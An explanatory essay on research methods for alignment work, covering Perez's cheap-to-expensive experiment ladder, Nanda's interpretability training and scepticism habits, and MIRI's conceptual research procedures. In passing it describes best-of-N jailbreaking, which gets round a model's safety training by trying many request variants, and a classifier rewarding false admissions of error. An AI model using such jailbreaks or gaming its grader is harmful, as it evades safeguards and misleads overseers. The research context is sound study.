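Rough estimates may be good enough. In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) asked two motorcycle mechanics in what order they would check an engine's parts for a given fault. They compared these orders with those from a ratio rule that used the mechanics' own estimates of times and probabilities. The ratio rule cut the expected time by 14% on average, and it still did better when the estimates were off by a factor of up to about 2.5. Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated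 these times rather than measuring them in a workshop. The mechanics also disagreed starkly about the probabilities, including which parts fail most often, although both had years of experience with the same kind of machine. A researcher trying something nobody has done before will probably make worse estimates than they did.

The sorting rule also assumes that the parts are independent, but Steinhardt himself says that steps usually interact. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order becomes NP-complete when the outcomes depend on each other, or when some tasks must come before others in an arbitrary pattern. This means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every large case. That hardly matters for a project with six parts, because a computer can check all 720 orderings. But the researcher would still have to guess how the result of each part changes the chances of all the others.

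A quick check can also be wrong, and a researcher who drops a good idea because of a bad 20-minute test may lose far more than the four hours they were trying to save. Steinhardt's strict standard for ruling things out helps prevent this, but meeting it takes time too. When experiments are quick, it may be simpler to try a lot of ideas than to estimate anything about them.

The calculations are least useful when the goal isn't fixed. In them, a project either succeeds or fails, and the earlier work is worthless if it fails. Steinhardt admits that the real question is often how interesting a problem the researcher can solve, but he doesn't think this changes much. It probably changes more in alignment, where people often don't know the right questions to ask, as Nanda says of the start of a project. A researcher who is still looking for a question can't estimate how likely each part is to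 succeed, and a part that fails may turn out to be the result worth writing up.

Steinhardt's evidence that this advice works is that his own output rose, though he says other changes also helped. The arithmetic is sound whatever caused his improvement, but readers can't use it to work out how often their own projects fail in ways that a different order or a quick check would have caught.

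## How do the guides say to run experiments on language models quickly?

Many experiments on language models take less time to run than it would take to estimate their chance of success, so the guides focus more on keeping every test small than on sorting a list of tasks. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* gives the most detailed advice. It builds on Steinhardt's rule, and Perez thinks that choosing the quickest test can give ten or more times as much information per hour.

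### What Perez looks for in a collaborator

Perez starts from what his strong collaborators do, and gives each ability a rough weight.

| Ability | Weight | What a strong collaborator does |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing ideas fast | 45% | Agrees on an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Finds out why a method fails, fixes it, and picks good next steps between meetings |
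| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Chooses the right question and measurement, and runs the right version first |
| High-level direction | 10% | Works out which research directions matter, and tests new ones without being told to |
| Communication | 5% | Writes messages and draws plots that take little time to understand |
| Other | 5% | Helps teammates, takes feedback well, suggests improvements |

He groups the top two rows as "getting ideas to work quickly", which makes 70% of the total.

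The weights partly reflect that Perez often chooses the direction himself when he works with junior people, so he needs them mainly to carry it out. The 20% for direction doesn't mean that direction contributes a fifth of a project's value, and someone who works alone has to choose the direction too.

Perez doesn't think these abilities depend much on talent. He was still bad at implementing things quickly six months into research, and he met some of the other criteria only after five years. He expects most people to do well on the criteria after 6 to 18 months of trying.

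### From chat messages to reinforcement learning

Perez tries versions of an idea in a fixed order, from cheapest to most expensive, and skips a step only when he has a very strong reason. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model can learn to report its own mistakes. The model gets a total wrong while doing the accounts for a small charity, and the researcher wants the summary it then writes for the treasurer to mention the error.

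1. **Chat messages.** The researcher sends 10 to 100 messages to several models in an ordinary chat window, with accounts that contain a known error. If the summaries leave it out, the researcher rewrites the prompt, for instance to tell the model to recheck every total first. This takes an afternoon at most and reveals problems that are hard to foresee.
2. **A few examples in the prompt.** The researcher writes 1 to 10 model summaries by hand and adds them to the prompt. Writing them also forces the researcher to decide what a good summary is.
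3. **Many examples in the prompt.** The researcher finds a set of accounts with honest summaries and puts in as many as will fit. This gives some idea of what training on those examples would do, without any training.
4. **Best-of-N sampling.** The model writes N summaries, and a classifier, which can be another language model with a suitable prompt, picks the best one. Perez calls 8 samples all right and 100 great. He finds that this often scores as well as reinforcement learning or better, and it needs little adjustment.
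5. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The researcher trains the model further on examples of good summaries. This can take some work, because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.
6. **Reinforcement learning.** The researcher trains the model by rewarding summaries that score well. Perez treats this as a last resort because it takes more time, more computing power and more complicated code.

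Best-of-N sampling is a good test to run before reinforcement learning because both push towards whatever gets a high score. If the classifier gives a high score to any summary that admits an error, the best of 100 summaries may admit errors that the model never made. Reinforcement learning would probably teach the model to do the same, but the researcher would find out only after training it.

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, January 2025) extends Perez's advice to software and coding habits. A researcher commenting on that post also recommends trying prompting before supervised training, and supervised training before reinforcement learning, and adds that people often don't need either kind of training.

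When fine-tuning, Perez checks that the test loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new examples, is lower than guessing would give. With two possible answers, giving each a 50% chance results in a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Researchers train preference models to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and often use them to pick the best sample. Perez warns that these models' scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. To compare across prompts, he also scores a standard refusal to each prompt. If a summary scores 2 and the refusal scores 1, the estimated chance that people would prefer the summary is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%.

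Perez designed this order for getting a model to do something, so researchers need to be careful when using it to study what a model does by default. A researcher who has rewritten the prompt fifty times knows that the model can report its mistakes, but not how often it would do so if a treasurer typed an ordinary prompt.

### The overnight loop

Most of a project's time goes to what Perez calls the execution phase, where his limit of about 16 hours per run makes a difference. A 16-hour run started at 5 p.m. is ready at 9 a.m., but a 30-hour run finishes at 11 p.m. the next day and is read the following morning. Over four working weeks, the longer runs allow 10 rounds instead of 20. When runs take eight hours or more, Perez wants one in progress at least half the time.

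Researchers can shorten a run by using a smaller model, a shorter prompt or shorter answers. They can also cut the test set to 1,000 items, or even 300. Perez found 300 to be the minimum for clean trends in some experiments of his, and calls 1,000 pretty safe. How safe it is depends on what the researcher is trying to measure:

| Test items | 95% margin of error on a rate near 50% | Chance of never seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers |
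|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5.7 points | 74% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 37% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | Under 0.01% |

A 20-point difference between two prompts will show up clearly in 300 items, but a 3-point difference may be noise. Alignment researchers often care about rare behaviour, which a small test set can easily miss, making a model look safer than it is. The items also have to be a random sample. The same commenter on the workflow post points out that some datasets aren't shuffled, so the first 300 items may differ from the rest.

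Perez also suggests plotting most language-model data on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line that the researcher can extend to predict larger experiments. In his work on best-of-N jailbreaking, which gets round a model's safety training by trying many versions of a request, the straight line appeared only when his team plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate against computing power, with both axes logarithmic. A researcher who tries enough scales will eventually find one that makes a curve look straight, so it helps to fit the line to the small runs alone and check that it predicts the large ones.

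Perez gives reading papers low priority because a researcher usually learns more from running an experiment. He makes exceptions for the start of a project, for a closely related paper that appears in the middle of one, and for subjects with a lot of relevant earlier work. For other papers, the title, abstract and first figure are usually enough.

### Updates and meetings

A collaborator who meets a supervisor once a week can spend most of that week on something the supervisor would have advised against. Perez therefore asks for a short message after every full day of work, saying what the person did last and how it went, what they will do next, and what is slowing them down. The message has to include enough detail for someone who has forgotten the experiment, because he may not be able to interpret the result if one detail is missing, and he might not read the clarification for another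 12 hours.

For the weekly meeting, he asks collaborators to bring slides with plots or tables, a ranked list of next steps, their questions, and a rough time for each item. He wants them to propose next steps even when unsure, because the others know less about the experiments and can more easily rank a list than write one. He also asks for a private conversation every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, since people tend to book too few.

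These rules are for junior collaborators, and Perez invites people with two or more first-author papers to work more independently. The rules also assume an attentive supervisor. Someone working alone can still write the daily message, and will at least notice when their planned next step has stayed the same for several days.

### Touching reality

Perez writes for people who already run experiments, while Lawrence Chan's *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2023) is for newcomers who delay running them. Chan describes someone who reads a few papers, forms an ambitious hypothesis and spends months on a detailed plan, only to find that the parts don't work as expected. By touching reality he means getting concrete feedback on an idea, usually from an experiment and less often from a formal theory precise enough to prove new theorems in.

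Chan gives four reasons for doing this early. A newcomer's ideas may be bad. Published ideas may be bad too, or their papers may claim more than their results support. Methods that do work often depend on details that the papers leave out. A concrete example makes an idea easier to explain, so other people are more likely to give relevant feedback.

Chan once spent months with a research group on a method that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which keep track of their own uncertainty. He trusted the impressive papers about them, and nothing came of the project. An engineer in the group later found that many of the algorithms, including the one they had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. Chan thinks testing on a few toy problems at the start would have saved him a lot of effort.

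To get feedback sooner, Chan recommends looking for whatever could make the project fail, building toy examples, and replacing difficult components with stand-ins. To study a debate between two language models, for example, a researcher can have people play the models first. He also recommends finding good collaborators, who are better at thinking of obvious tests for an idea than the person who had it. Scott Emmons replied that toy examples can mislead, because improvements on toy problems in deep learning often disappear on real ones. He prefers simple experiments on real models, such as writing a prompt instead of training a model. Chan added a note agreeing that toy results aren't enough.

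Chan reviewed his post in December 2024 and found that the core idea had held up, but he no longer actively recommended the post because alignment researchers had become much more empirical and other people had written the same advice. The original post also warned against the opposite mistake of trusting results without asking why they happen, and ending up searching almost blindly for small improvements. He thought this mistake was less common among alignment researchers in 2023, but the warning against it may be the more relevant one for someone who follows Perez's advice today.

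### Should researchers rule ideas out or just try more of them?

A commenter on Perez's post questioned how well Steinhardt's advice to rule out whole approaches suits this work. The commenter thought that disproving an abstract idea in deep learning is hard, perhaps impossible, and that one failed attempt teaches little that applies elsewhere. They thought it would therefore be better to try many different approaches until one produces a deep insight that does apply elsewhere.

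To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one idea in five is good. A quick attempt succeeds with 30% of the good ideas, because the others need some detail the researcher hasn't got right, and seems to succeed with 5% of the bad ones by luck. A failed attempt lowers the chance that the idea is good only from 20% to 16%, while a success raises it to 60%. Since a failure here is only weak evidence against an idea, it makes sense to move on quickly and wait for a success.

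Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in his teaching slides *Velocity in Research* that nearly every project has a swamp, a long period in which nothing works. Someone who tries ten different ideas in a week and fails at all of them has made little progress but has high velocity, and Bernstein would be thrilled with that week. To raise velocity, he tells students to separate what is essential for answering this week's question from everything they can fake, simplify or leave out. For example, when his team wanted to know whether one-hour starter tasks could identify skilled freelancers, they wrote a few tasks by hand, posted them as jobs and graded the results themselves, without building any software.

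Besides velocity, the other half of Bernstein's method is to find the biggest risk in the project and turn it into a question that about a week's work can answer. He explains this in *Vectoring in Research*. Steinhardt similarly advises starting with the part most likely to make the project fail.

Miranda (2026), who teaches Bernstein's method, gives an example from language models. Researchers had reported that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Miranda and two colleagues suspected that the jumps came from the way people measured the abilities. The cause could be an all-or-nothing scoring rule, test sets too small to register a weak ability, or too few models of different sizes. Adding models would have meant training ones that cost at least a million dollars each, and enlarging the test sets would have meant hiring people to write questions. Changing the scoring rule only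 required changing one step of the evaluation, so it was the right place to start. Miranda explained the choice years after the paper had succeeded, but the reasoning about cost doesn't depend on that success.

Perez agrees that velocity helps people escape from swamps, but adds that they should rarely be in one when they work on language models, because the field moves so fast that there are easy discoveries to make elsewhere. A researcher who is stuck has probably already made the easy ones on that problem. Bernstein, by contrast, warns that people typically give up after a week in the swamp and that their next project will have a swamp too.

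Perez's advice suits someone who wants to learn as much as possible about new models, where one interesting behaviour may be as good as another. It is less suited to someone who chose a problem for its importance, since a problem's difficulty is no reason to think it matters less. Perez says his tips don't cover how to choose a project.

The reader's objection is right about broad ideas, since no number of failures can show that training will never make models honest about their mistakes. But it is too strong for narrow ones. The researcher with the charity accounts can point to the wrong total and ask the model to check it. If the model still can't find the error, prompts that ask it to be more open won't help, so one message has ruled them all out for that model. A stronger model might find the error, so the researcher should save the message and try it on the next release.

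### What has aged

Some of the 2024 details are out of date, including the small models that Perez recommends and a dead link to advice on fine-tuning settings. The workflow post from January 2025 calls Devin, a coding agent that then cost $500 a month, promising but not yet seamless. By 2026, *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* described working practices built around a coding agent. Agents also weaken one of Perez's reasons for leaving reinforcement learning until last, which is that the code is complicated. His other reason, that it takes longer and uses more computing power, still holds. Reading a few dozen outputs before training anything is also still worthwhile.

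### What speed costs

In the example with made-up numbers, 40% of the apparent successes are bad ideas that passed by chance. A researcher who tries 20 ideas will see two successes on average, and is quite likely to write up something false. Repeating both experiments on new test items takes little work and would catch nearly all the false successes, as long as the researcher does this before getting attached to the result. Best-of-N sampling can also make a method look better than it is if the same classifier picks the answers and grades them, so a person or a different model should grade them.

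Code written quickly also has more bugs. Hughes and Perez distinguish two ways of working. In de-risk mode, the researcher works in a notebook, a document that mixes code and results, and doesn't worry about tidiness or testing. Perez spends about 75% of his time this way, and about 50 lines of notebook code were enough to show that one of his best-known attacks on language models was promising. In extended project mode, the team moves the code into proper scripts and members review one another's changes, because one bug could mean repeating days or weeks of experiments. They advise switching when an idea has shown promise and the project is about to need more people or computing power.

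Hughes and Perez say that rewriting the code at this point often catches bugs, since notebooks let people run steps out of order. But researchers only rewrite code for ideas that seemed to work, so nobody goes back to look for a bug that made a good idea fail. The commenter on their post lists several mistakes that could make a good idea fail, such as trying only one learning rate or giving up after training on fewer than 1,000 examples. Perez tells collaborators that every experiment is a win if they learn something from it, but they learn something false from a failure caused by a bug.

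One protection is to include a case with a known answer. The researcher with the charity accounts could add a few summaries that clearly state the error and check that the classifier gives them high scores. If it doesn't, the problem is in the classifier, and the low scores for the other summaries are not evidence about the model.

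## What do the guides to mechanistic interpretability tell a beginner to do?

Beginners in mechanistic interpretability get much more advice on doubting a result than Perez gives his collaborators. Most of that advice comes from Nanda's 2025 posts on his research process and his guide for beginners.

### Four stages

Nanda divides a project into four stages, each with its own goal:

1. Ideation: choose a fruitful problem.
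2. Exploration: gain information about the problem, often without any hypothesis.
3. Understanding: find enough evidence to be convinced that a specific hypothesis is true or false.
4. Distillation: compress the findings into a few rigorous claims and communicate them.

Researchers often move back and forth between these stages. Someone who finds a hole in the argument while writing may have to go back to exploring, which Nanda considers normal.

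He thinks junior researchers often get stuck early in a project because they believe they are testing hypotheses when they are still exploring. They think they should have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they don't. In his experience, researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what the plan should be. He recommends things to do without a hypothesis, such as reading the model's answers, changing the prompt, or looking through the dataset. If he still has no ideas, he sets a timer for five minutes and lists whatever he is curious about.

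Exploring for longer before testing helps with a weakness in Platt's method, which begins with a list of hypotheses that may not include the right one. Nanda says that most of the probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet", so someone who starts testing as soon as one plausible explanation turns up will often test a wrong one.

Nanda bases the diagnosis on supervising more than 20 papers, though he doesn't say how many stuck beginners it fits. Some may be stuck because they know too few techniques, and he calls being stuck largely a matter of skill. Telling them it is fine to be confused won't help much until they know more ways to examine a model.

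### One project from start to finish

When a person sends a message to a chat model, the software puts a special marker at the end of it. One of Nanda's example hypotheses is that chat models store a summary of the message at this marker. A beginner's project on this hypothesis might go as follows, with invented results.

In the ideation stage, the beginner starts with a vague question, such as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. This is far too broad for a week's work, so they narrow it to where a small chat model represents the topic of a request, such as food.

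They then explore for a day or two. They read the replies to a few dozen messages and train linear probes (simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input) to distinguish requests about food from requests about money, law or travel. A probe on the first word of the message does little better than guessing, but a probe on the marker is right 95% of the time.

The probe shows only that the information is present at the marker. This isn't enough to conclude that the model stores a summary there, because the model may never use that information. While writing a reply, a language model can also attend to every word of the message, so it may get the topic from those words instead.

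In the understanding stage, the beginner looks for an experiment whose result depends on whether the model relies on the marker or the words. One option is activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The beginner runs the model on a request about food, but replaces the marker's activations with those from a request about money. The reply should shift towards money if the model relies on the marker, and stay about food if it relies on the words.

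The beginner tries five pairs of requests, and the reply switches topic in all five. But they chose these pairs themselves and probably picked ones that contrast sharply. In 50 pairs drawn at random, the reply switches topic in 31, or 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 74%. Copying the activations of an ordinary word instead switches the topic in only 2 of 50, so the effect is real but smaller than the first five pairs suggested.

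The beginner distils this into a claim narrower than the original idea. In this model, the marker carries enough information about the topic of a short request to change the reply in about 60% of random pairs. The write-up should include some randomly chosen failures. It should also say that the beginner tested only one small model and that long messages may work differently.

### How Nanda tries not to fool himself

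Nanda's three main mindsets are truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast. He has found that telling people to be more sceptical doesn't work very well, because researchers who aren't sceptical enough don't realise it, so he recommends specific habits.

One piece of advice is to look for alternative explanations. Before testing a hypothesis, a researcher can spend five minutes listing ways it could be false. They should then ask whether the result was more likely under this hypothesis or under a rival. Nanda often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that it didn't test.

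Another habit is to compare a method with strong baselines. Someone who makes a model more cheerful by altering its activations should check whether asking it to be cheerful works just as well. People tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than the baseline. Nanda's example is a method for making a model lose some of its knowledge. The original explanation was that it worked by finding a meaningful direction in the activations, but others later found that a random direction did just as well if the change was large enough to break the model.

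Nanda also wants case studies to use random samples, since researchers can easily pick flattering examples by accident. He makes an exception for claims that something happens at least once, which need only one trustworthy example.

These habits matter most when a result is exciting. Nanda argues that most true results are dull, while a fair number of false ones are exciting. Suppose that 40 of 100 results are true, and that 10% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones look exciting. Then 4 true results and 18 false ones look exciting, so only about 18% of exciting results are true, compared with 40% of all results.

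Nanda estimates that at least 50% of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough, though he doesn't say which papers he has in mind or how he assessed them. He is also sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the last year or two is substantially false.

In one project, he worked out which algorithm a small network should be using before his team had its main evidence. The evidence fitted his prediction and he felt very confident, but later researchers found that the network was doing something different that involved the same branch of mathematics. Predicting a result stops a researcher from inventing a story to fit it afterwards, but the same result may also follow from a different explanation.

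### Choosing what to do next, and doing it quickly

Nanda writes down an overall goal for the project, usually measured in months, a sub-goal measured in weeks, and an objective measured in days. For the chat model, these might be to understand what chat training adds to a model, to find out whether the marker holds a summary, and to finish the 50 random pairs by Friday.

He advises researchers to check at least once a day that they are doing the most important thing, and to do a longer review every week, asking what progress they have made, what took the most time, what blocked them, what confuses them, and how to avoid repeating their mistakes. Between these checks they should just carry out the plan, because it is hard to concentrate on an experiment while wondering whether it is the best one.

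Nanda's main advice on speed is to keep feedback loops short. He tries code on the smallest model he can before moving to the one he is interested in, and runs a rough experiment before a conclusive one that takes more resources. He wants beginners to consider, before any experiment longer than 30 minutes, whether something else would teach them more per minute. He also suggests that they log their time for a day or two, since inefficiencies are often hard to notice but easy to fix. When experiments are quick, he thinks a beginner should aim for a new plot every few minutes.

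Working this quickly produces flukes, so *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) recommends doubting any exploratory result that doesn't reach p < 0.001. If someone makes 200 comparisons and none has a real effect, about 10 will pass the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, but there is only an 18% chance that any will pass p < 0.001.

### A beginner's first months

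In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda allows at most a month for the basics, by which he means about 200 working hours. In that time the learner becomes fluent in linear algebra, writes a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models), and learns to use one interpretability library. They also learn four techniques well enough to code them, with help from documentation and language models:

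- activation patching
- linear probes
- sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features that people can often interpret
- finding the pieces of text that most strongly activate some part of a network

Beginners should read at least one paper carefully and skim the others. Nanda warns that they won't feel finished when the month is over and tells them to move on anyway.

For the next two to four weeks, they do throwaway projects of one to five days each. One option is to repeat a published result on a newer model and then extend it. Another is to try as many methods as possible to find a secret word that someone has trained a model to keep. If they have learned nothing for two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick a new problem. When a project ends, they spend at least an hour reviewing what worked and what they would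 do differently.

Beginners then work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they drop the project unless it looks truly promising, so a project runs long only if they have decided several times to continue it. They also start practising how to come up with ideas by spending an hour writing down at least 20. For the best few, they ask what success would look like and how surprised they would be if a month's work turned up nothing.

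Nanda based this order on how quickly a person finds out whether they did something well. The table shows examples of each kind of skill and what beginners can rely on before they develop that skill.

| Time until feedback | Skills | What beginners can rely on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting one result | Nothing, because they practise these first |
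| Days | Exploring without getting stuck; understanding the field's concepts | A list of standard techniques to try |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up | Time limits, or a mentor's judgment |
| Months | Coming up with good ideas | A published paper to extend, or a mentor's idea |

Someone who gets feedback every half hour has about 400 chances to learn in 200 hours, while someone who spends six months on each idea gets two a year. Skills with fast feedback also help people learn from slow feedback. When a project fails, a researcher who often makes coding mistakes can't tell whether the idea was bad or they tested it badly, so they learn little about ideas from six months of work.

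Nanda has noticed that new researchers often feel sure of a direction well before they can recognise a bad one. He thinks it can be useful to pursue such a direction once or twice and find out it was wrong, especially when a project takes days rather than months.

Nanda selects his own trainees with a similar exercise. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* (2025), he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. About 32 would enter a five-week online phase that ended with a two-week sprint in pairs, and the roughly eight with the best sprint projects would go on to 12 weeks of supervised research. He says his trainees, who are often new to the field, can publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But he selected them for doing well on short projects and met them every week, so their success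 isn't much evidence of what someone can achieve with only the guide.

### Writing a paper

Nanda believes readers will remember only a few sentences of a paper, so he advises researchers to reduce the project to one to three specific claims, work out the best evidence for each, and cut or move to an appendix whatever doesn't support them. The wording of a claim should match its evidence. One good example is enough to show that something can happen, but a claim that it generally happens needs evidence from many different settings.

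The researcher then expands the list of claims in steps:

1. Write a bullet-point outline of the introduction.
2. Outline the whole paper.
3. Draft the figures.
4. Turn the outline into prose.
5. Edit it repeatedly.

Nanda recommends getting feedback after each step, because a supervisor can correct an outline much more easily than eight pages of dense prose. He suggests, half joking, spending equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because many readers don't read past the abstract. He usually tells people to start writing a month before a conference deadline and to check their experiments before they start. Ideally they check every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, and repeat the critical ones using a different method where possible.

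He wants authors to state the limitations of their work, since they know its weaknesses better than any reader. He thinks much less of a paper if he finds a serious limitation that it doesn't mention. He isn't sure whether honesty about limitations makes a paper easier or harder to publish. As a compromise, he suggests that people who need publications do the best science they can for most of the project, package it for the conference at the end, and undo any changes that made the paper worse before posting it online.

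Nanda also regrets how much papers leave out. The standard format favors claims that an author can defend and leaves little room for the steps it took to get an experiment working, a misunderstanding that lasted for months, or a hunch about the big picture. He often finds these the most valuable part of a project and suggests putting them in an appendix or a blog post.

His advice that beginners leave writing until later is harder to accept. He says himself that people often don't understand a project until they write it up, and he asks MATS applicants for a write-up after about 12 hours of work. A polished paper would waste a beginner's time, but a page on what they now believe and why takes perhaps an hour, and they could write it during the review he already recommends after each small project.

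### The 2022 guide and other groups

Nanda's earlier beginner's guide, from 2022, was also practical, and recommended spending at least a third of one's time writing code. It set targets for learning the basics, such as training a small network to recognise handwritten digits and understanding 80% of the solutions in a tutorial, but no time limit. Readers could then build on a paper, work on one of 200 open problems he had listed, or read more widely in the field.

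The 2025 guide gives the same approach more structure, with the one-month limit, the small projects and the rules for when to stop. The subject matter changed most. In 2022, Nanda recommended studying tiny models and papers that identify circuits, the parts of a network responsible for one behaviour. By 2025, he no longer recommended work on toy models trained on artificial tasks, including the kind he was known for, and said that finding a circuit was no longer enough for a new contribution. He had also concluded that fully reverse-engineering a model was basically doomed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's move to proxy tasks on current models.

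Someone who followed the 2022 guide closely could therefore have spent months becoming good at a kind of research that its author later gave up. Their practice at running experiments and doubting results would still have been useful. The topics in the 2025 guide may also become outdated, so Nanda dates many of its recommendations to early September 2025.

Other groups have mostly written courses for their own students. In Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025), students spent the first part of the winter learning one common interpretability method a week, through a short lecture, a practical session and homework, and then did a small independent project. Nanda's beginners work in the same order, but the course's weekly schedule gave students less freedom to move on early.

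The Bau Lab, an interpretability group, ran a more ambitious course at Northeastern University (2026). Each team had a PhD student from another field, one or more computer science students and a mentor from the lab, and aimed to write a publishable paper on how language models encode concepts from that student's field. This gives beginners another way to manage without a talent for ideas, because the PhD student already knows which questions in the field are interesting. The course outline in the Bau Lab's *Week 0* starts with benchmarking, then covers methods for seven weeks, and includes scepticism among the advanced topics in weeks 9 to 11. Nanda would have beginners practise scepticism in their first small projects. His order seems safer, since someone who spends weeks learning a method before learning how it misleads may already trust it.

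The teachers of another course, *AI Interpretability*, would rather see a partial answer to an interesting question than a complete answer to a boring one. They ask for a one-page proposal in week 9, halfway through the term, that gives a question, a reason it matters and an approach. This is compatible with Nanda's advice that beginners don't need a plan while they are exploring, because students can explore for several weeks before writing the proposal.

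Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes how the interpretability company's researchers use AI agents to run experiments. Goodfire found that the most important tool was one that lets an agent work in a notebook. Nanda also recommends notebooks to people.

### Which advice depends on quick experiments

Interpretability researchers can work like this because their experiments are unusually convenient. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on using agents for this research, points out that most experiments need only a model and some computing power. Researchers can also test many causal claims directly by changing part of the model and seeing what happens.

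Much of Nanda's advice depends on fast experiments. Someone whose experiments take five minutes can run 24 of them before reaching the two-hour limit for trying something else. If each experiment ran overnight, 24 results would take almost five working weeks, so the researcher would have to change approach after far fewer results and would more often abandon something that was about to work.

Nanda's advice to explore without a plan also depends on fast experiments. He doesn't mind believing something false for a while, provided that he keeps running experiments that could expose it. A false belief that lasts an afternoon does little harm, but it could take a month to correct if each experiment means training a model for a week. Researchers whose experiments are that slow need to spend longer choosing and de-risking each one before they start. Dropping a project by default after a two-week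 sprint also makes less sense when the sprint gives only two results.

Some interpretability work is slow too. Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of computing power, and models too large for one graphics processor are awkward to work with. Nanda tells beginners to avoid projects that need much computing power, which is sensible while they are learning. But people who always follow this advice will choose questions they can study in small models, and will need to check whether their answers also hold for larger ones.

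His habits for doubting a result depend much less on how fast experiments run. Random samples and strong baselines are useful in any experiment. Listing ways to be wrong is even more useful when experiments are slow, because five minutes of listing may save a week of training instead of a few minutes of plotting.

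## How does one do research when no experiment can settle the question?

Conceptual researchers often have no experiment to run, so they need other ways to find out that they are wrong, and they have written down several.

### Following one's own confusion

MIRI's field guide (2019) sets out a procedure that one person or a small group can follow:

1. **List questions.** The researcher writes down what confuses them or what they don't know how to do. If nothing comes to mind, they tell themselves that they must know how to solve the whole problem, and describe the solution until they get stuck.
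2. **Choose one by interest.** They keep the others in view in case the first runs dry.
3. **Clarify it.** They write down everything they think they know about the question without worrying whether it is true. Then they rework these notes into claims that are definitely true or false.
4. **Keep clarifying.** They look for the simplest case that still confuses them, and follow side questions for as long as they stay curious. If they arrive at a precise result, they write it up properly.

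Suppose a researcher is confused about how well one program could predict another, and writes, "A clever enough program could predict what any AI will do." To make this definitely true or false, they treat an AI as a program that chooses left or right, and ask whether a single predictor could give the correct answer for every such program. No predictor can, because somebody could write an AI that contains a copy of the predictor, runs it on the AI's own code, and does the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor answers left, the AI goes right, and if the predictor never answers, it has failed anyway. The researcher can now ask the sharper question of how much a predictor can still get right about an AI that has a copy of it.

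MIRI wouldn't mind that this researcher has added nothing to the field by using an old computer science trick. It argues against thinking of research as studying what others have worked out and then contributing something new. There is always more to study, and nobody can tell in advance how much they need, so beginners keep hesitating or lean on authority. They also start absorbing information for its own sake. MIRI advises them to read a paper when they need it for one of their own questions, and wants groups to spend fewer than half their meetings, ideally under a third, on existing material.

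MIRI says that working on one's own understanding gives a faster feedback loop than trying to add to the world's knowledge. It does, because a researcher can tell the same afternoon whether they can now do something they couldn't do before. But neither this feedback nor their own curiosity shows whether the question matters for alignment, or whether somebody answered it decades ago. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, whom MIRI had once supported, credits MIRI with solid contributions but says it engaged too little with earlier research, out of hubris. That is one person's opinion, but it is the mistake one would expect from people who follow MIRI's advice too far.

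### How much to read first

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth says beginners should read early, both to learn which strategies have already failed and to pick up enough of the field's vocabulary to explain their own ideas. He quotes the researcher Adam Shimi's observation that people who set out to go in a direction nobody has tried mostly end up going in the most obvious one, which everybody has tried.

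Wentworth's remedy is to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory in his own work on agency. If an idea needs only programming and some machine learning, he tells readers to write it up anyway but not to be surprised if somebody has already done it. He also considers it a promising sign when a newcomer finds an existing strategy obviously wrong for reasons that most LessWrong readers wouldn't notice.

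*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash and Thomas Larsen, 2022) claims that a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year. One reader asked how, and another, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that many people in the field seem to assume that newcomers are in their early twenties and have no other expertise. Older newcomers probably need different warnings, and they are the most likely to have the unusual knowledge that Wentworth wants.

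*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a newer guide by tsvibt, is more sceptical of reading. It suggests starting with Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and not reading much more, because nobody has a list of the right problems. But tsvibt also warns against questioning assumptions to avoid what others have learned. The typical case is a newcomer who asks "alignment to what?" because that is the easiest assumption to question, and then doesn't listen to the answer.

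These writers disagree more about how much to read than about why. A beginner can learn from other people's work why an approach failed, which is hard to find out alone without repeating the failure, but can't expect to learn which question to work on.

### Talking to one person at a time

MIRI has found that research conversations go better when mostly two people talk in any five-minute stretch. One, the transmitter, tries to convey something, such as a confusion, a chain of reasoning or a piece of background, and the other, the receiver, tries to understand it.

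The receiver's main job is to stop the transmitter's idea from turning into something more familiar. If the transmitter says that a safe AI should be unsure what people want, the receiver could take this to mean that the AI guesses at people's wishes and improves its guesses by watching them. It could also mean that the AI acts only when every plausible guess recommends the same action. MIRI suggests finding at least two such interpretations and asking a question that separates them. Here the receiver could ask what the AI should do when two guesses conflict. The first AI might go with the more likely guess, while the second would do nothing.

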